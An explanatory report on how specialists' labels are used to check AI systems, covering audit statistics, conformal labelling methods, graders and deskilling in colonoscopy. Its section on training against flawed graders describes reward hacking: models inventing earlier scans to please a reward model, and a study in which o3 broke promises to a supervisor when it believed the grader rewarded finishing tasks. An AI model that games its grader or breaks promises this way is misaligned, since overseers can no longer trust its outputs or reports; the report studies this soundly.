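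Lewis and colleagues avoid this by fixing the stopping point in advance. The team labels a random sample before the review begins, then counts how many of the sample's relevant documents the review has found. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the review must find all 14 relevant documents in a sample that contains 14, or 135 in a sample that contains 158. It can't miss any of the 14 because a review with 80% recall would find them all about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), which is already close to the 5% limit.

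In the experiments, a larger sample usually reduced the total work because the review could stop sooner. The exception was a very rare category, where the sample contained about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one, so finding even 14 relevant documents required reading more than 5,700.

### CARED: a random audit of every batch

An audit can also control which labels skip review. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* describes a method called CARED for naming the types of cell in tissue images. The mix of cells and their appearance change as a pathologist moves across a slide, so a threshold that works in one region may fail in the next. CARED therefore adjusts its thresholds after every batch of about 500 cells:

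1. A classifier scores each cell for every possible type.
2. For each type, the software looks at recently audited cells of that type and sets a cutoff that about 90% of them would reach.
3. Each new cell gets a prediction set, which lists every type whose score reaches its cutoff.
4. The software picks 10% of the batch at random for an expert to label.
5. If another cell's set contains one type, that type becomes its automatic label. If the set is empty, the cell gets the type with the highest score. Cells with two or more types in their sets wait for an expert, who can use the set as a shortlist.
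6. The expert's labels from step 4 change the cutoffs for the next batch.

Write a for the share of cells of a given type that the cutoff should exclude, which starts at 0.10. After each audit, the software calculates

new a = old a + γ(0.10n − e)

where n is the number of audited cells of that type, e is the number whose prediction set left out the true type, and γ is a small step size. Suppose the expert identifies 20 duct cells in a pancreas batch and five of their sets left out "duct cell". With γ = 0.001, a falls from 0.100 to 0.100 + 0.001 × (2 − 5) = 0.097. The cutoff drops slightly, more sets include "duct cell", and fewer cells get an automatic label.

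CARED's guarantee depends on a simple inequality. An automatic label can be wrong only if the true type was missing from the set, so

wrong automatic labels / all cells ≤ sets without the true type / all cells

The left side is the annotation error and the right side is the coverage error. The updates bring the coverage error among audited cells towards 10%. The software picks those cells at random, so the coverage error among the other cells also approaches 10%, no matter how the tissue changes.

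The researchers tested CARED on about 315,000 cells from pancreas, lung and ovary slides, using labels based on gene activity in place of an expert's answers. When they audited 10% of cells and set a 10% error target, the cumulative annotation error stayed below the target. The share of all cells that skipped expert review reached 70% in lung tissue with four cell types, the highest in the tests. In the pancreas, almost none of the rare hormone-producing cells got automatic labels, because the classifier was unreliable on them.

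The researchers also compared CARED with using fixed cutoffs, set once from ten randomly chosen batches of pancreas cells. Over 200 repetitions, the final coverage error varied widely around 10% with fixed cutoffs but stayed close to 10% with CARED.

### What the 10% target allows

CARED's guarantee applies in the long run, so individual batches can be much worse. If nine batches have a 5% error rate and a tenth has 55%, the average is still 10%. If the bad batch covers most of one patient's slide, that average is little help to the patient. Error rates for rare cell types also take longer to approach the target because each audit includes few of those cells.

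The 10% is also a share of all cells, including those that never get an automatic label. If 70% of cells get automatic labels and 10% of all cells are mislabelled, about 14% of the automatic labels are wrong. The guarantee also covers the unaudited cells separately, which lowers the maximum to about 13%. If only 20% of cells got automatic labels, 45% of those labels could be wrong without exceeding the target. These are worst cases, but it would be a mistake to read "10% error" as the error rate of the automatic labels. The paper lists controlling that rate as future work.

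CARED applies the target to each true cell type separately, so it can't meet the target by labelling common cells well and rare ones badly. But meeting the target is still little guide to how far to trust a particular label. Out of 1,000 pancreas cells, about 452 are duct cells and 20 are hormone-producing cells. Mislabelling 10% of the duct cells as hormone-producing would add 45 wrong labels to a group with at most 20 right ones.

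Finally, the guarantee assumes that the expert's label is correct. In the demonstration screen, each audited cell is outlined in the colour of the classifier's top-scoring type, and the expert changes the label if it is wrong. The expert may therefore anchor on the classifier's suggestion. Suppose the expert accepts the classifier's wrong label half the time when a set omits the true type. The records would then show only half of the omissions, and CARED would raise its cutoffs until the recorded error reached 10% and the real error was about 20%. The main tests could not reveal this problem because their gene-based labels did not depend on the classifier's suggestions. Hiding the colour until the expert has chosen a label would be an easy improvement.

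### PAC Labels and Conformal Labeling

Two earlier methods offer different guarantees. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) starts with a fixed dataset that a model has already labelled, and a measure of the model's uncertainty about each label. Experts label a random sample. For each possible uncertainty cutoff, the software uses this sample to calculate an upper limit on the errors that would remain if experts labelled only the cases above that cutoff. It then chooses a cutoff whose limit is within the target, and experts label every case above it.

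In one test, GPT-4o labelled the attitudes to global warming in news headlines, with a target of at most 5% errors across the dataset. A fixed rule that accepted every label with a stated uncertainty below 10% left 10.1% of the dataset mislabelled, though the same rule left only 3.0% mislabelled in a test on the political bias of articles. On the headlines, PAC Labels kept the error below 5% in at least 95% of runs, but it saved only 28% of the expert labels, compared with 63% for the fixed rule.

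As with CARED, the target covers the expert's labels as well as the model's. If 28% of the headline labels are automatic and contain all the errors, a 5% error rate overall means that about 18% of the automatic labels are wrong. GPT-4o mislabelled 25% of all the headlines, so the automatic labels might be only moderately more accurate than its labels overall.

Conformal Labeling limits the error rate among the automatic labels it accepts. In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) start with cases that people have labelled and pick out those the model got wrong. The software then compares the model's confidence in each new label with its confidence in those mistakes. If the model was as confident in only 3 of 200 known mistakes, the new label is probably right. A statistical procedure for testing many cases at once determines how many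 labels to accept.

With a target error rate of 10%, the method accepted 73% of the labels from an image classifier that was wrong on 23% of ImageNet photographs, and 10.0% of the accepted labels were wrong. A small language model was wrong on 40% of medical exam questions, so the method accepted only 21% of its answers, of which 9.9% were wrong. These are averages over 1,000 runs, so the error rate in a single run can exceed the target. The guarantee also requires the labelled cases and the new ones to come from the same source, so it does not cover the changing slides that CARED was built for.

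| Method | What the target limits | When the limit holds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC Labels | Errors as a share of the whole dataset | With a chosen probability, such as 95% | A random sample of that dataset |
| Conformal Labeling | Errors as a share of accepted automatic labels | On average over repeated runs | Labelled and new cases from the same source |
| CARED | Errors as a share of all cells of each true type | In the long run | A random audit of every batch |

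Conformal Labeling's target is the easiest to interpret, but meeting it would not be enough to protect the hospital's patients. Only 2.7% of the 740 unreviewed labels are wrong, which would meet a 5% target even though the classifier misses 10% of disease cases. For a rare disease, a separate error limit for each true category, as in CARED, is more useful.

### What 24 correct labels out of 24 can show

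All of these guarantees require enough checked labels. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, built reference labels for information such as dosages and visit schedules in 23 clinical-trial protocols. One person and two language models each produced a set of answers. A third model, GPT-5, chose among or combined these answers and gave each decision a confidence score.

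Two human experts then split the 40 decisions with the lowest confidence between them and confirmed 35. Both also reviewed 24 randomly chosen items from the rest and confirmed them all. Babaeipour and colleagues concluded that their labels were about as accurate as "fully manual double-blind annotation".

The random sample is too small to support that. If a share q of the labels is wrong, the chance that n random labels are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that the sample leaves plausible:

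q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 24, q is about 12%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the sample size and gives 12.5%. The second expert makes each of the 24 verdicts more trustworthy but doesn't increase the number of items. The experts appear to have judged answers that the model had already chosen, so anchoring may have contributed to the perfect score. The study did not include a double-blind annotation for comparison.

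The table shows how many randomly chosen labels a team must check to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than a given limit.

| Limit on the error rate | Labels to check if none is wrong | Labels to check if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The team has to choose the sample size before it sees the results. If it checks 59 labels, finds a mistake and then adds 34 more to reach 93, it has given itself two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

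### An audit the hospital could run

An audit of only unflagged scans is not blind if the radiologist knows how the hospital chose them, because she then knows that the classifier labelled every one "no disease". The hospital could instead draw 135 scans at random from all 1,000 before anyone reviews them. About 100 would be unflagged and 35 flagged, and the screen would show no labels or scores. Since she reads the flagged scans anyway, the audit adds only about 100 readings.

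Some of the scans need a second reader because auditors make mistakes too. Suppose the radiologist recognises 80% of the cases the classifier missed and wrongly sees disease in 5% of healthy scans. Among the 100 unflagged scans, she would find about two real misses and report about five false ones. Without a second opinion, the hospital would greatly overestimate how much disease the classifier misses.

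A second radiologist should therefore reread every unflagged scan that the first one calls diseased, mixed with perhaps 20 of the other unflagged scans, without knowing the first reader's answers. The usual adjudication procedure can settle their disagreements. The 20 extra scans stop the second reader from assuming that every scan is suspicious. Over many audits, they also give some idea of how much disease the first reader overlooks. This affects the guarantee, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume in their calculation that audit labels are correct. If the readers recognise only 80% of missed cases, an audit that finds none allows for about 25 missed cases instead of 20.

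The hospital should correct the labels of any missed cases and contact the patients, but while it uses the audit scans to judge a classifier, it should not also use them to train the classifier or choose its threshold. Suppose the audit finds three missed cases, and engineers lower the threshold just enough to flag them. The classifier will then have no misses on the same sample, although most of the other 17 missed cases may still be below the new threshold. Once the engineers have used the results to change the system, the hospital can add the audit scans to the training data, but it needs a new random sample to test the next version.

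## Reviewing AI outputs that specialists find hard to judge

An audit works only if the specialist can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A radiologist usually can, at least with a second reader and an earlier scan. Judging a long computer program, a new physics calculation or a research plan is much harder. AI systems now produce all of these in large numbers, so developers use other models to grade them. Specialists' labels are used to train and test those graders.

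There are several kinds of grader. A reward model scores outputs during training. A safety classifier labels text or behaviour as safe or unsafe. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that follows written grading instructions, so it may need expert labels only for testing.

### From one judgement to a trained model

Suppose the hospital in our invented example uses a language model to write reports on its scans, and the model produces two drafts for scan 412. Both drafts describe the shadow as a harmless scar, but draft B adds that it has not changed since a scan two years earlier. The radiologist prefers B because it gives a reason that another doctor can check.

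Her choice becomes a training example for a reward model. If the reward model gives the drafts scores s_A and s_B, a standard formula turns the difference into a predicted chance that she prefers B:

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

Before training, the reward model might score A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, which implies a 31% chance that she prefers B. Training might move the scores to 0.5 and 1.5, which raises the chance to 73%. Training also changes the scores of similar drafts.

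The language model then writes thousands of new reports, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of report that score highly. This is a form of reinforcement learning.

The reward model may have wrongly learned from her to give high scores to any report that mentions an unchanged earlier scan. Its only input is the text of the report, so it can't check whether that scan exists. If it does score reports this way, the language model can raise its score by making up an earlier scan.

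Suppose 1 draft in 100 contains an invented comparison, and the reward model scores those drafts above all the honest ones. If the software writes one draft per scan, 1% of the reports contain an invention. If it writes 100 drafts per scan and keeps the one with the highest score, the share is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The reward model is equally accurate in both cases. But in the second, the software searches for high scores, and the highest scores go to outputs the reward model has misjudged. Reinforcement learning carries the same risk, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more common.

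### Training against a flawed grader

A model trained this way may learn to seek the grader's approval in general, a tendency called reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because the model behaves as its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They ran the experiment on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training.

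| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when its training documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, became much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift in its behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results don't show how the released o3 behaves, because the tested versions had no safety training.

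A specialist who grades outputs blind can't see the difference either, because she would approve an honest report from both kinds of model. More labels of the same sort may not help because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, training has nothing to penalise when a model correctly anticipates the grader's preferences. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", though this is an impression, not a measurement.

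### Expert labels as worked examples for a judge

Expert labels can also improve a judge without retraining it. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, describe a method for judging whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, acted safely. It works from logs of what agents did:

1. A language model notes the setting, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour in each log.
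2. Software groups similar logs and picks about a tenth of them as representatives, each with a human "safe" or "unsafe" label.
3. The language model writes out reasoning that leads to each of those labels.
4. For a new log, the software finds the three most similar examples and shows them to the same model, which then gives its verdict.

With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the judge, the method raised accuracy on a set of security cases from 72.3% to 93.2%. Individual human annotators averaged 94.3%. On an older test, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 96.1%, but only to 82.8% when the software picked the three examples at random. Expert labels therefore helped mainly with cases similar to those the experts had judged.

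The experts supplied only the labels, and the language model wrote the reasons. If an expert mislabels a log, the model will write an argument for the wrong answer, and the software will show that argument whenever a similar case comes up. Luo and colleagues report that faulty labels reduce the improvement.

ASSEBench is a dataset of 2,293 logs built to test judges. Language models helped sort the logs into categories, and experts reviewed the results. The experts gave the "safe" and "unsafe" labels themselves, so anchoring on a model's suggestion is a more direct concern for the categories than for the labels. It could still have affected a label if an expert saw a suggested risk type before making the final decision.

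### Helping people check AI answers

If a reviewer struggles to find mistakes, a model can point them out. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), summarising earlier work, reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. It also mentions a trade-off between making critiques thorough and avoiding invented problems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a reviewer who gets a persuasive explanation with the answer might always defer to it.

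Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, studied two remedies: dividing the cases between people and AI, and changing what the people see. The task was to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran the rater 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict, using the share of valid runs that gave it as the confidence score. The 475 human raters in the first round came from a crowdwork site and were not specialists.

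The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and the human majority vote about 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater only 60.5%. Leaving just those sentences to people therefore improved overall accuracy:

87.7% + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%

The researchers chose 0.62 because it was among the best cutoffs for these same sentences, so the result is slightly inflated. But a range of cutoffs below 0.74 also did better than the AI rater alone.

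The percentages imply that the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, of which about 125 were in sentences where it was confident. People never saw those sentences under this division of work, so even perfect human raters could not have raised accuracy above about 93.5%.

For the second remedy, nine groups of raters each saw a different selection of the AI rater's work, and a tenth group had no help. The table compares some of those nine groups with the tenth on the 280 uncertain sentences.

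| What raters saw | When the AI rater was right | When the AI rater was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (71.3% → 79.3%) | No clear change (61.5% → 64.0%) |
| All of that, plus reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| All of that, plus a confidence score | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Verdict and confidence score only | Better | Worse |
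| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

The quotations were the only form of assistance that helped raters when the AI rater was right and did no harm when it was wrong. They raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, though the table's two figures for unassisted raters imply a starting average closer to 67%, so the exact size of the gain is unclear. Quotations probably worked better because raters could check them instead of simply accepting a verdict.

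Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% with quotations and a majority vote on the uncertain sentences. Some of this rise may reflect practice, because the assisted raters worked later and could include earlier participants. Individual raters without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly in the final round, up from 75.1% in the first. By then the quotations made no measurable difference, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made raters significantly worse. A team that tests a review screen on new staff should therefore test it again once those staff have experience.

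### Proposals on which experts disagree

Fact-checkers can look for a source, but a research proposal has no correct answer to look up, so the only available label may be an expert's opinion of it.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict such opinions. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal, and each researcher had about six minutes per proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

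Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When researchers reported strong confidence in their revised judgements, they agreed with researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Agreement was between 42% and 59% for every other combination of confidence and stage (before or after discussion), so discussion seems to have helped only when researchers were also confident.

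The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. Among researchers who had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%, but this more direct comparison covers only 50 pairs.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, matching 60% of the labels. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had scores statistically indistinguishable from guessing, although those two were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

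The 77% measures agreement on pairs chosen because one expert had a clear preference. It doesn't measure how often experts are right about proposals, because nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which succeeded. A model that matched every label would have learned to predict these researchers' opinions, including any mistakes they share.

The transcripts show why the researchers found it so hard to agree. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work, both of which discussion can resolve. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Experiments might settle the disagreements over expectations, but somebody has to decide how much weight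 each criterion gets.

### Mistakes in the experts' answers

A physics calculation has a correct answer, but the expert may not have found it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. Many contributors adapted a problem from a recent paper, for example by reducing the number of dimensions, so that nobody could look up the answer.

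OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for under $3 each on average. It first seemed to have got several more wrong, but when the organisers took these cases back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once these were corrected, the model's answers to those problems were all correct. The one problem it failed was to find the equation behind a given curve, and the solution depended partly on a play on the question's wording. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also had experts re-grade physics tests, and found that some evaluations were broken and that leading models had nearly solved the main benchmarks.

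Answers got a second look when the model and the contributor disagreed, so a mistake they shared could have gone unnoticed. Shared mistakes are less likely here than with scans, because two readers can easily both miss a disease, but two separate calculations rarely produce the same wrong number to several digits. They are more likely when both calculations use the same faulty formula, or when the contributor used an AI tool to solve the problem, as some did.

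A specialist's override should carry less weight when the model is usually right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. A specialist catches 40 of the 50 but also rejects 10% of the 950 right answers, which is 95. If she replaces every answer she rejects, she fixes at most 40 errors and, assuming her replacements for right answers are wrong, adds 95. The total rises from 50 to at least 105.

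Write e for the model's error rate, d for the share of errors she catches and f for the share of right answers she rejects. Her overrides improve accuracy only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

With these numbers, the model has to be wrong more than 11% of the time. Below that rate, her objections are more useful as a reason for a second check. In the example, someone would re-examine 135 answers and find 40 real mistakes. The physicists did much the same when they went back to the contributors instead of trusting the answer key.

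### What a specialist can add when the model is usually right

A specialist who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to check part of it. In one of the physics problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used formulas for five dimensions although the problem had four. An expert could spot this mistake without doing the calculation. In a set of linked problems, GLM made an early sign error that carried through to later answers, so checking the first steps might have exposed the later errors too.

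Better models make mistakes that are harder to find by checking the calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data for one problem from a relevant paper, although the question specified different data. Every step after that could be correct, so a reviewer who checked only the calculation could approve the wrong answer. She also has to compare the model's assumptions with the question.

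Specialists can also test an answer against evidence that the model did not produce. A radiologist can order a biopsy, and a physicist can repeat a calculation by another method. For research ideas, *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were AI proposals rated them closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who judged by presentation would therefore overrate them. Published papers are an imperfect standard, since they partly reflect what is fashionable.

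However, models can often find the same evidence faster. In the fact-checking study, the AI rater found the quotations that helped people. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 physics problems without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. The specialist's advantage is therefore in evidence that the model can't get, such as the result of a new test on a patient. For some questions, nobody may get useful evidence in time. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the work needed to manage AI risks reaches conclusions that can't practically be tested by experiment.

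Finally, specialists set the criteria for judging outputs. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people want. The choice of criteria can also affect which AI judge appears better. For ASSEBench, experts labelled ambiguous safety logs twice, once strictly and once leniently, and which of two AI judges performed better depended on which set of labels counted as correct.

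| Judge, without worked examples | Accuracy, strict labels | Accuracy, lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% |

Specialists cannot determine which standard to adopt through skill at reading logs alone, because the choice depends on how much risk the people affected will accept. They have no special claim to decide that by themselves, and the disagreements in *TASTE* suggest that they would often disagree about it. Their criteria may also drift as they see more outputs.

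A grader may not follow the criteria even when they are clear. *TASTE* gave models the same instructions as human researchers, including not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When two proposals came from the same question, the models' explanations still relied mainly on that question 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 pairs. A specialist who writes the criteria therefore still has to check the grader's decisions against blind labels, including in cases where a poor answer is most likely to look good.

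## How working with a classifier changes a specialist's skill

The quality of a blind label depends on the specialist's unaided ability, which regular work with a classifier could weaken or strengthen.

Working with a classifier could weaken a specialist's skill by taking away practice. Without the classifier, a radiologist at the invented hospital looks for disease in all 1,000 scans. With it, she reviews only the 260 scans already labelled "disease". She still practises rejecting false alarms, but she gets almost no practice at finding disease unprompted. If her unaided ability declines as a result, this is called deskilling.

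The specialist could also learn from the loop, because her queue contains many hard cases and adjudication shows which ones she got wrong. The radiologist who thought scan 412 showed disease can learn from the earlier scan that the shadow was a scar, which she might never have found out in ordinary work. She learns only if somebody tells her the outcome and the outcome is right.

The best evidence on both effects comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to help examine patients. None of these doctors were labelling data to retrain a classifier.

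### Unaided detection at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel through a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen, which was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared the three months before installation with the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations with the software in place.

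| Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the detection rate, so the odds before were 0.284 / 0.716, or about 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives 0.27, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 21.5%. The 31% fall in the odds is therefore a fall of about 24% in the proportion of patients in whom doctors found adenomas.

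Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was marking growths.

### Whether lost skill explains the fall

Other changes that winter could also have lowered the detection rate. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could examine more patients who came for other reasons. The number of these diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

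In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that the extra workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. But the counts leave out the screening examinations that had stopped, so the total workload may have risen much less.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger. The statistical model adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over 60, so it treated patients of 61 and 79 as the same age. In over a third of cases, the reason for the examination was unknown. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remained after adjustment. She also notes that it is unclear whether the later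 patients who had an unaided examination were selected purely by chance.

The 25.3% rate with AI suggests that detection fell in all the later examinations. An earlier trial found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth. Dividing 25.3% by 1.2 to remove that gain gives 21%, close to the unaided rate of 22.4%. The later patients could have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors could have become less careful whether the software was on or off. The study had no group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

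The fall also varied a lot between centres.

| Centre | Unaided, before | Unaided, after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues offer a simpler possibility, regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period has probably had some luck, and its next rate will tend to be lower. Regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at centres 2 and 4, but neither rose. It may explain why centre 3's rate fell the furthest, but it doesn't explain the overall decline.

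Osmani also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. The study did not record how long they spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't show whether they had begun to hurry. Doctors can correct a careless habit quickly, but they would need retraining to recover a lost skill. They detected advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at nearly the same rate as before, and found eight cancers after the change and six before. They seem to have mainly missed less serious growths, though the numbers are small.

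In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may pay more attention to the rest, such as exposing hidden stretches of bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital lets doctors lose the abilities they need when the tool fails. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to this and other letters in the same issue, describing their study as "hypothesis-generating" and calling for trials to test whether the effect was real.

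### Later studies of endoscopists

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline at one hospital over a much longer period of three years. Half of the hospital's examination rooms had AI, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients from those rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the others.

They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether results are above or below a target. In a simple version with a target of 25%, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. After 100 examinations with 30 detections, the total is 30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25 = 5, or five more detections than the target. A steady rise means the doctor is consistently beating the target.

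Doctors whose detection rates were at least 25% before AI was introduced improved in their unaided examinations. The others showed no significant change. Three years of ordinary practice could have produced the improvement, and the study had no comparison group without AI. Practice could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed to a different possible harm in the same data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, which might mean that the software distracts them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answered that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so the software was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. The team thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause of the gap.

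Henry and East also cited high-grade adenomas, which the reply puts at 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. The counts are almost the same, 79 and 72, in two equal groups of patients. The percentages fit these counts only if they are shares of all the growths found, and many more growths were found with AI. Most of the apparent difference in high-grade adenomas therefore comes from that larger total, but the difference in cancers remains.

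Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how endoscopists perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. Those in the "inexperienced" group had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm.

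| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly afterwards. The inexperienced group's unaided rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the odds ratio is close to 1, which suggests little learning. Most of the rise occurred because three doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

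The Norwegian and Polish results are less contradictory than they seem. For the experienced doctors, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28% to 23%, so the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also did not count growths under 5 mm, and it tested doctors after the software was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once AI is removed. That would fit a habit of waiting for the software's marks better than a permanent loss of skill.

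A different concern is that trainees may never acquire a skill that AI supplies from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided examinations each performed after training. Those who had trained with AI did better, finding adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seemed to inspect the bowel for longer, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully, although inspection times were missing for 38% of examinations.

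The comparison includes 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and nobody assigned them to a training method at random. If detection rates vary between doctors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two groups of three has a standard error of 5 × √(2/3), or about 4 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily come from which doctors were in each group.

### What carries over to labelling

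Endoscopists search live video during a procedure, while a radiologist labelling stored scans can stop, zoom in and return to a case. She may also read many scans without AI in her other work. The detection rates from colonoscopy therefore can't be used to predict how much skill she would lose.

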